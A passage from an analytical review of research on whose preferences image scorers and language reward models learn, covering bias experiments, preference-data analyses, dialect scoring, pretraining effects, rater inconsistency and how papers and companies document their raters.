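| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Scorer with labels favoring men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Scorer with labels favoring women | −0.74 | 65% |

Cai and colleagues say that PickScore and both versions of HPS v2 started from CLIP. The rise from −0.07 to +0.60 therefore came from training on HPD v2, though the cause could be the contractors, their instructions or the images. Most of PickScore's slight preference for women was already present in CLIP, so it is weak evidence about Pick-a-Pic's users.

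HPS v2.1 is harder to interpret because its training data are unreleased. Readers can't tell whether the 57 documented contractors supplied its ratings, or whether its raters followed those contractors' ranking guide, which Mannering and colleagues use to explain the scorer's bias.

The last two rows come from the researchers' most informative experiment. They made 2.94 million pairs of images, each with one image of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one dataset they marked the man's image as better in every pair, and in the other they marked the woman's. They added the same supplementary pairs from HPD v2 to both datasets, then trained a scorer on each, starting from CLIP. Only the labels differed, so they must explain why the two scorers favored different genders.

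The experiment shows that preferences can pass from labels to a scorer and then to a generator. It doesn't show that real raters have such preferences, because the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and no pool of people would choose men, or women, in every pair. The size of a scorer's bias also didn't predict its effect on the videos. HPS v2.1 favored women far less than the specially trained scorer did, yet it reduced the men's share slightly more. Cai and colleagues didn't train the video model against CLIP, so it's unclear how much a scorer that wasn't trained on preferences would have changed the videos.

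The next table shows which of the four possible sources differ in each comparison.

| Comparison | Raters | Instructions | Images | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two instructions, Mannering and colleagues | Same website | Different | Same stock | None |
| ImageReward and PickScore, Mannering and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| HPS and ImageReward, Abdel Magid and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | Different |
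| CLIP and HPS v2.0, Cai and colleagues | HPS v2.0 only | HPS v2.0 only | HPS v2.0 only | Same |
| Reversed labels, Cai and colleagues | Artificial labels | None | Same | Same |

To attribute a bias to raters, researchers would need to change only the raters, and none of these comparisons does that.

### Showing the same images to different people

Other researchers have compared ratings of the same images, which at least shows whether people's tastes differ enough to matter. *Jury Duty* (2026) generated pairs of images that differed only in a cultural cue and collected ratings from pools of people from different cultures. The pools agreed on what the images showed, but their evaluations correlated at −0.12. A scorer fitted to one pool's evaluations would have been almost useless for predicting the other's. However, these images were designed to bring out cultural differences, and the disagreement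 was smaller in a repeat with 30 pairs of real photographs.

Maerten and colleagues used more ordinary subjects, such as landscapes, interiors and food. About 200 people rated the aesthetic quality of 5,077 generated images, with roughly 15 ratings per image. The LAION predictor's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with these people's average ratings. The correlation for HPSv3 was 0.51, although it had learned from a different group of raters, which suggests that the two groups share many tastes.

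The raters still disagreed about many individual pairs. A model that gives an image the same score for every rater can be right about only half of these opposing choices. The researchers' model, which uses information about each person, was right 61% of the time for people whose earlier ratings it had learned from and 55% of the time for new people. Individual taste is therefore more than random noise, but hard to predict.

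Maerten and colleagues also found that their model produced more saturated colors when they optimized images for younger people. They conclude that existing scorers, which reward saturation, have overfitted to the tastes of dominant groups of annotators. This fits HPSv3, most of whose annotators were 40 or younger. But they didn't train a scorer on older people's ratings to see whether the saturation would disappear. Participants also liked the images optimized for HPSv3 less than the originals, so its high scores for strong colors could be another error that optimization exploited.

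A scorer can learn a specific person's judgments if researchers train it to. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with two disability organizations in Kenya and one in the United States. Each community chose a lead, who asked its members how they wanted to be shown and then rated generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers aimed for 300 ratings per community and trained a separate scorer for each. The scorers predicted the communities' ratings significantly better than standard image metrics did, but one was unreliable because its community supplied fewer ratings. The researchers cite Coyne's idea of authority to justify relying on a single rater. The images each community rated were based on its own photographs and descriptions, so differences between the scorers may not come from the raters alone.

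Maerten and colleagues' dataset would allow a more direct test. It contains each rater's age, gender and nationality, and everyone answered the same question. Researchers could fit one scorer to younger people's ratings and another to older people's, using the same images and pretrained model. If only the first scorer gave saturated colors higher scores, the difference would most likely come from the raters.

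## Whether language preference data carry their raters' values

Most researchers who looked for bias in image scorers tested scorers that were already trained. For language, researchers have also examined the preference data directly to find which qualities distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. These differences show what a dataset rewards, but, as with images, they don't necessarily show what the raters value.

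### Labeling the values in a conversation

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to classify the values in preference data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, and narrowed 2,361 articles to 120. From these they derived seven categories: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, empathy and helpfulness, well-being and peace, and justice and rights.

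Five researchers then labeled each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's dialogues, with the one category that seemed dominant. In a trial on 200 items, their agreement was 0.85 after adjusting for chance. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of HH-RLHF, on WebGPT (OpenAI's collection of answers to questions that required web research), and on Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions and GPT-4's answers to them). When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, they found 84% correct.

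| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets are oriented toward information and contain too little about justice, well-being and civility. They worry that models trained on such data will perform poorly in situations that require ethical reasoning.

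The first two columns are almost identical, so the figures measure what people talked about and very little of what raters preferred. The method was unlikely to find a difference because the chosen and rejected versions of a dialogue are the same until the final reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer dialogues it may not have reached the part that differed. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the first answer in each pair, whether or not the rater had preferred it.

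Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories come from Western sources and that a different list could produce different results. Reading the items by hand also turned up chosen responses that a model should not imitate. In one, the assistant cheerfully joined in when a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that does use the raters' choices. It also doesn't need a list of values in advance. It has three steps:

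1. A text-embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few reusable features. It learns 32 features per dataset and uses about four for any one pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of some quality, and a negative value means that the second does.
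2. A language model reads five pairs with a high value for a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
3. The researchers estimate how each remaining feature affects the choice, using

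P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and α is a constant. If β is positive, raters tended to choose responses with more of that feature, after allowing for length.

The first two steps ignore the raters' choices and find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the qualities in which the responses differ. The third step finds the expressed preferences.

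The features explain some datasets much better than others. On data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, they achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so the readable features miss most of what made Anthropic's raters predictable. The method finds correlations, so Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that a feature caused the raters' choices.

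### Different raters or different tasks

Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets: the five in the table below, PKU-SafeRLHF, and a mixture of data for training the open model Tulu 3. They first removed non-English text and questions with objectively correct answers. The numbers are percentage-point changes in a response's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Favored | Disfavored |
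|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors' votes on answers to their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Reddit | Upvotes on comments that people wrote | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10); slang (+7) | – |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Recruited participants | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
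| Community Alignment | Recruited raters | Practical steps (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

To compare the datasets, the researchers had a language model mark the same qualities in 10,000 response pairs from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors strongly favored an informal tone, the quality PRISM's participants disliked most. Developers often mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the contradictory preferences may cancel out or affect a model unpredictably.

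The Reddit data come from conversations between people, while the other datasets contain chatbots' responses. The same person could upvote a joke on Reddit and reject one from a chatbot when paid to judge its helpfulness, so these data aren't enough to conclude that Reddit users have a better sense of humor than paid raters.

The tasks also explain much of the disagreement about refusals. Someone who types a request into LMArena usually wants it fulfilled. In the harmlessness task, Anthropic's raters picked the more harmful response, which the dataset records as rejected. A reader could predict both results from the tasks without knowing anyone's age, nationality or politics.

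Responses that emphasized sustainability did very badly in Community Alignment, even though about 75% of its raters describe themselves as being in the political center or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The dataset's creators had asked a model for responses with "diverse values", so people who wanted travel tips, for example, sometimes got environmental advice. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize sustainability even where a user has asked about it.

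PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the model responses in each dataset could reveal different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all, while Community Alignment's varied more in subject matter and advice.

Individual raters in Community Alignment differed, most of all over format. Raters preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They model raters' individual weights as a bell curve, with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22 for sustainability. On that curve, about 10% of raters favored sustainability. The weight also varied significantly with raters' country and politics, but the paper reports only p-values, not the size of the differences. The pool would need a very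 different makeup to reverse the overall result.

### Overruling LMArena's voters

Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the labels. They found LMArena pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the 1,000 pairs where this difference was clearest, then trained a reward model on the altered data.

Before the labels were changed, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, where guessing would score 25%. Afterward, it scored 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. Since the prompts, responses and pretrained model stayed the same, the new labels must have caused the improvement. The original score, far below chance, shows that the reward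 model had learned the voters' dislike of refusals.

The repaired reward model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the researchers didn't use it to train a chatbot. They call the original votes "misaligned", which presupposes that the developers' view of safety should prevail over the voters' and is an example of what Coyne calls extension.

### Scores for African American Language

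*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 public reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, from the first version of RewardBench. Software rewrote each text using rules for AAL grammar and pronunciation that AAL speakers had helped check. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One reward model preferred a refusal for the original question but the answer "1234" for the rewritten one.

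The researchers also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, which measures the difference between average scores relative to their spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Positive values mean that mainstream English scored higher.

| Test | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the better response | Accuracy 4 points lower in AAL on average; significant for 12 of 17 models | – |
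| Scoring software-translated responses | All 17 models favored mainstream English | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Scoring texts written by people | 6 models favored mainstream English, 9 favored AAL, 2 showed no significant difference | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replying to an AAL prompt | All 17 models favored a reply in mainstream English | 0.34 to 0.85 |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If reward models penalized AAL in general, they should have penalized it in texts that people wrote. Mire and colleagues point out that those texts are mostly social media posts with no prompt, so they barely resemble the data used to train reward models. But the translated texts are also flawed, since AAL speakers in an earlier test rated the naturalness of such translations at only about 3 out of 5. The reward models may have penalized odd spelling, much as some image scorers penalized any alteration of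 a photograph. Researchers could check this by altering the same texts just as heavily in a way unrelated to AAL.

It is also unclear whether a reward model should favor replies in AAL. Finch and colleagues (2025), whom Mire and colleagues cite, found that AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The reward models' lower accuracy on AAL text is easier to call a defect, because translation into AAL was supposed to leave the meaning unchanged. AAL speakers would get a worse product if chatbots trained on these rewards made the same mistakes.

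None of these tests shows where the bias came from. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference data and suggest this as a partial explanation. Raters' prejudice and pretraining are other possible causes. Three of the reward models have "Mistral-7B", an open language model, in their names, and their effect sizes on the translated texts were 1.03, 0.73 and 0.62. The pretrained model therefore can't explain everything, but the paper doesn't separate the raters' influence from other differences in training.

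### What the pretrained model contributes

Because a reward model starts from a language model, it may favor some answers before it learns from any rater. To investigate this, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

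The new study covered ten public reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency", such as success and skills, and "communion", such as love and friends. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. The underlying language models had the same leanings, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

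Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two after that many. A pair of public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings as well.

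The researchers trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, that differed only in the pretrained model, so the same raters' choices can produce different rewards. The choices also had an effect, since training moved the two reward models toward each other. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama model.

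Christian and colleagues write that preference training cannot readily overcome the values from pretraining. Their own result with 100,000 comparisons does not support so strong a claim, and HH-RLHF alone has about 170,000 comparisons. They also test reward models on one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, which few raters ever compare, so preference data give the models little guidance there. Movva and colleagues doubt whether an earlier version of this work extends to realistic prompts, and Christian and colleagues reply that longer answers showed similar patterns. Raters' choices probably matter more on subjects they judge often, such as refusals.

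### Ratings without a stable preference

The argument so far depends on raters having preferences to pass on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such people had no real opinion but answered anyway. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

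Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

| Check | What researchers do | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Show the same item again later | The rater has no real opinion |
| Framing | Reword the item without changing its meaning | The rater formed an opinion on the spot |
| Order | Present the same responses in reverse order | The rater took a shortcut |
| Cross-item | Ask about several items that involve the same value | The rater has no coherent position |

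The checks can't catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "kind" while others take it to mean "informative". Researchers have to find such differences in other ways, for example by interviewing raters.

In 20% of 683 cases where a PRISM participant rated nearly identical items twice, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a lack of any real opinion. But PRISM's participants scored several responses side by side, so the same greeting might have received a 10 next to better replies and a 100 next to worse ones.

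They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure apparently comes from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs with matching prompts. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four opening responses each, which would produce up to about 48,000 pairs of different responses to the same prompt. If the figure is based on those pairs, many of the inconsistencies are just participants preferring one response to another.

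There is better evidence on how framing affects ratings. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens if developers remove inconsistent raters. They grouped PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

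inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance for random groups of that rater's scores.

Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, removing them also moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. But in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the harm ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the lower ratings of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

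Raters can also get a higher variance by distinguishing between prompts, without changing their mind. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about self-harm at 90 each. Another scores three of them at 90 and the other two, which come from people looking for ways to stay safe, at 20. The second rater has the higher variance but may have read the prompts more carefully. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters can change many labels, but not that the excluded raters lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

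Purely random ratings would weaken a reward without reversing it. If 80% of thoughtful raters prefer response A, but 30% of all ratings are coin tosses, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of comparisons, and A's lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.90. Wording effects are more serious, because they can push many raters in the same direction.

### Predicting a reward from its raters

Naming the rater pool would help a reader predict a reward mainly on questions where groups disagree and the responses reflect that disagreement. For instance, PRISM's model rankings changed with participants' region, and the preferences of Community Alignment's raters differed by country and politics. The jury-learning experiment showed that demographic labels are less informative about individual raters. In PluriHarms, raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences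 in how inconsistently they rated, so a table of ages and nationalities wouldn't help a reader anticipate unstable ratings either.

The task is more informative than the raters' values about the strongest patterns in Movva and colleagues' results. A reader who knows that LMArena's visitors judge answers to their own requests can guess that refusals will lose. A reader would need to know how the responses were written to predict the result for sustainability. Two developers with the same ratings can end up with different rewards on abstract questions about values because one started from Llama and the other from Gemma.

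None of these studies trains reward models that differ only in whose real choices they learned from, so they don't measure how much of a reward comes from the raters. Community Alignment would allow the same kind of test as Maerten and colleagues' image ratings, because some of its prompts have ratings from at least ten people. For example, researchers could train separate reward models for left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

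Until someone does this, readers who want to know how a reward model scores refusals or dialects will learn more by testing it on sample responses than by reading about its raters. But these tests can't identify the raters, since people in almost any pool might prefer a direct answer to an evasive one.

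## How often papers say whose preferences they use

Tests of a finished reward model can't identify its raters, so readers depend on what researchers and companies write about them. Several researchers have reviewed large sets of papers or company reports and counted how many describe the people whose judgments they use. These researchers reviewed different documents and used different standards for what counts as a description, and none sampled only preference-optimization papers.

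### Ninety-four papers on value alignment

The most recent count comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each:

- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which used people's comparisons to train agents in games and simulations
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Anthropic researchers proposed that models should be helpful, honest and harmless
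- the InstructGPT paper
- the paper by Bai and colleagues on Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

They then looked for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and dealt with value alignment. They found 576, sorted them by number of citations, and kept 94 after dropping those that used the term only in passing.

Two of five coders, all co-authors, read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Most questions had two possible answers plus "not applicable". For example, the coders recorded whether a paper defined values, whether it treated them as preferences or principles, and whether it said whose values the research was aligning a model to. If people had supplied preferences, they also checked whether the paper gave the number of raters.

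In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They used preferences to represent values in 82% of papers and principles in 9%. In 91%, they didn't name a specific group whose values a model should follow. In 77% of the papers with human raters, they didn't report how many raters they used. Most of those who did report a number used fewer than 100 people. The exception was OpenAssistant, which had about 13,000 volunteers.

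The 82% is partly due to the choice of the four original papers, which all involve learning from people's preferences. Papers that cite them are likely to do the same. The finding about definitions has some support from a different sample. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023, found by searching a general research database. It describes their definitions of value alignment as diverse and often shallow. Some papers had no definition, even though the review's selection rules favored papers that attempted one.

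The 91% is not the share of papers that conceal their raters, because a paper can describe its raters in detail without claiming that a model should follow their values. The sample also includes theoretical papers that had no raters to describe, such as a 2022 overview of the alignment problem. Papers that discuss only "human preferences" may not appear in a search for value alignment. The sampled papers were the ones most concerned with values, so they might state whose values they mean more carefully than the average method paper does, but Smart and colleagues didn't test this.

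The sample also seems to have missed much of the work on representative rater pools. PRISM, Collective Constitutional AI and the jury-learning dataset each drew on at least 1,000 people. If they had been among the 94 papers, OpenAssistant would not have been the only exception to the pattern of using fewer than 100 people. Sorting by citations favors older papers, and the 2024 cutoff excludes anything later.

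### How firm the percentages are

Smart and colleagues write that their coders agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the 15 rows in their table of agreement rates average about 70%. Only three rows reach 85%. The next table shows the four main findings. Kappa is agreement adjusted for chance.

| Finding | Share of papers | Coders agreed | Kappa | Share if every disputed paper went the other way |
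|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values not defined | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 | 54% |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 | 68% |
| No specific group named | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 | 71% |
| Size of rater pool omitted | 77% of those with human raters | 63.7% | 0.06 | – |

The last column is a deliberately harsh test that assumes the coders wrongly counted every paper they disagreed about. The first three findings would still hold for a majority of the sample. Their exact values are much less certain, especially the 91%, because the coders disagreed about 20% of papers and only 9% were counted as naming a group.

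The finding about pool size is less reliable, because the coders agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether a paper states the number of raters. They may have disagreed about when the question applied. If researchers reused Anthropic's dialogues, one coder could answer that they gave no number, while another could answer that the question didn't apply because they had hired no raters.

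The published figures also conflict. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, so at most 65 papers (69%) omitted it. The share would be lower if some of the 94 had no human raters. The share can't be 77%, because the 29 papers would then be 23% of about 126 papers, and there were only 94.

One explanation fits the numbers, although Smart and colleagues don't give it. Their charts pool all the coders' answers, and with two coders per paper there would be about 188 answers to each question. If 29 is the number of answers rather than papers, it could well be 23% of 126 answers, with the other 62 marked "not applicable". Roughly 63 papers would then have used human raters, and between 15 and 29 of them (a quarter to a half) would have said how many raters they used. Most would still omit the number, but the 77% would not be a precise rate.

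### A closer look at the people giving feedback

In their review *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) asked more directly who the raters were. They covered 95 papers on human preferences and values in language models, which they found by searching titles for keywords and then checking the papers' references. Of these, 50 described using feedback to train large language models.

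Almost all of the 50 papers relied on crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both, and most employed fewer than 100 people. Even in groups this small, a few people could supply much of the feedback. In WebGPT, for example, five people supplied half of it.

At least 13 papers relied on their own authors for part of the work. Some authors wrote starter questions, principles or test cases rather than acting as raters, and others judged the finished models. In one 2022 paper, two authors evaluated the results and two others supplied the feedback itself, so the model learned from the researchers' judgment instead of that of hired raters.

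Kirk and colleagues found that only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well, such as with a demographic breakdown, and that the majority didn't document them at all. That leaves at most 15 papers with partial information, such as the number of workers or the hiring platform. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in language-processing papers generally, which usually report recruitment but often omit demographics and training.

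At least six of the nine well-documented papers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepMind. They include the papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, two of the four that Smart and colleagues started from. The field's most cited papers therefore disclosed more than most others, and researchers who adopted their methods often didn't describe raters as thoroughly.

Kirk and colleagues also say that raters are "overwhelmingly" English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. If most papers say nothing about their raters, the description can only come from the minority that do, and it doesn't fit InstructGPT, one of the nine. Few of the raters who answered InstructGPT's survey were American, and most didn't have a master's degree. Some of the other papers recruited workers with Mechanical Turk's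 "Master" qualification, which rewards a good record on the site and isn't a university degree.

The review also can't describe current practice, because its search ended in February 2023, before DPO and the methods that followed it. It does list the nine papers by name, so readers can check whether they deserve the label "solid". Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching an anonymous identifier to every rating and publishing a statement about the raters' backgrounds, as PRISM later did.

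### The habits of machine learning papers

Researchers who say little about raters may be following the conventions of their field. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) provides a baseline from before preference optimization became common in language models. Birhane also co-authored the 2026 count. The 2021 study covered the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every quality presented as desirable.

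Performance was the most common value, in 96% of papers, followed by generalization to new data in 89%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. In 68% of papers, the researchers didn't mention any social need their work might serve. Another 17% mentioned one without justifying the connection, and the other 15% gave at least some justification. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned possible negative effects, and only one of those discussed them.

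The coders behind these figures agreed more closely than those in Smart and colleagues' study. Pairs of coders double-checked 40% of the papers, and their kappa scores for societal need and negative effects were 0.60 and 0.79. But Birhane and colleagues counted the qualities that researchers praise, not the people whose ratings those researchers use, and most machine learning papers from those years had no preference data. They also read only the parts of a paper that present its purpose and significance. Researchers often put details about raters in an appendix, so this approach would undercount these details.

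The baseline is therefore useful mainly for checking how unusual it is for a paper not to say whose preferences it uses. Before preference optimization spread, leading papers already justified their work by technical results and rarely discussed the people it might affect. A method paper that reports a higher win rate without describing the raters fits this tradition.

### Ten questions for model developers

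*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) used ten questions to examine the documentation that companies published for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents date from March 2022 (InstructGPT) to August 2025 (GPT-5).

Three of the questions cover what goals the developers set for the model, who chose the goals, and which goal takes priority when two conflict. Another three cover what task the raters did, how the developers hired, selected and prepared them, and where the prompts came from. The rest cover whether the developers filtered the ratings, how many they collected, how they used them in training, and whether they published them.

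The answers about hiring, selection and preparation show how much the families differ.

| Model family | Fullest account of the raters | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT: hiring, screening, number and demographics | Nothing further from GPT-4 on |
| Claude | Bai and colleagues: hiring, demographics and excerpts from the instructions | Data work platforms supply the workers |
| Llama | Llama 2: tests of reading, writing and judgment, perhaps only for people who wrote example answers | Nothing further |
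| Gemini | First version: diversity of gender, age and ethnicity considered for "certain" data work | Nothing further |
| Gemma | None | None |
| Qwen | None | None |

Chalkidis graded every answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account that meets the standards of open science. He gave high grades only to early GPT, Claude and Llama models. Anthropic was the only developer to publish preference data from the models in the survey. For half of the model families, the documents don't identify who chose the goals, and Chalkidis assumes that the development team chose them on the company's behalf.

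Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, several times as many as Anthropic had published, but gave neither the number of raters nor their demographics. Leaving out the instructions also matters, because they differ between projects. InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, whereas Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first if a prompt could lead to a problematic response. OpenAI's later reports don't give an order of priority, so readers can't tell which rule, if any, its newer raters followed.

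Chalkidis worked alone, so there is no agreement rate for the grades. Chalkidis also gets at least one detail wrong, reporting that 53% of InstructGPT's raters were "based" in Southeast Asia when that figure comes from the survey's question about ethnicity. These problems don't undermine the main finding, which depends on whole topics missing from the documents rather than small differences between grades.

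The decline is partly due to a change in the kind of document developers publish. InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant appeared in research papers about training methods, where readers expect an account of the data. Newer models come with reports that focus on test results, new abilities and safety checks. Chalkidis suggests two reasons besides commercial secrecy: developers may have had nothing new to say about human feedback, and they increasingly train on ratings and text produced by models. The report on Llama 3, for instance, says that models produced most of its training data.

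The newest reports in Chalkidis's survey, on GPT-5 and Claude 4, don't explain how the companies used human ratings, or whether they used any. A company that now relies mainly on AI feedback may have fewer raters to describe, but readers would still need to know that it relies on AI. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource rating work around the world, mainly to poorer countries, which the documents don't mention. The people who rated outputs for later models may not have resembled the small groups that answered surveys in 2022.

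Anthropic's more recent system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 include short passages on data workers, but they don't clearly break the pattern of declining disclosure. Two cards from one company can't show what OpenAI, Google and others now disclose, so the evidence for an industry-wide decline ends in 2025.

A broader measure shows a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The drop exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers also introduced new indicators and added companies. But in some cases, a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Anthropic's by 5.

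Only a few of the indicators concern the people who produce data, and one of these covers the instructions given to them. A company could therefore gain or lose many points on other topics, such as disclosure of its computing power, without telling readers anything about its raters. A company may also disclose nothing about such workers because it didn't use any. When the researchers asked companies for information in 2024, several replied that they hadn't used human labor to create training data.

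### Open models, closed preferences

Companies that release a model's weights rarely release the ratings as well. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Even Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets don't meet this standard.

Cost is part of the reason. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. A team that can't afford this often trains on AI feedback or uses somebody else's reward model, and either choice makes the original raters harder to trace. Companies with popular products can also collect preferences by showing users two responses and recording which one they choose. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company uses these choices for training or only to compare models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and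 AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

Lambert's standard applies to models, but some datasets come much closer to meeting it. Zhang and colleagues published the exact instructions for Community Alignment along with the ratings and the raters' backgrounds. They told raters not to consider what "the company or others might value", which rules out what Coyne calls extension. They also report that the typical rater made 67 comparisons and that nobody took part in more than 249 conversations. A developer could train an open model on this dataset alone and tell readers almost everything about whose preferences it used. But developers of leading models want ratings of their own models' responses, which Lambert says work better than ratings of other models' responses.

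### The missing counts

The counts provide little information about image generation, because Smart and colleagues selected papers on value alignment and Kirk and colleagues excluded models that handle anything besides language. The nearest equivalent is *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* by Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 37 papers, mainly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022, and found that people had judged the generated images in 20 of them.

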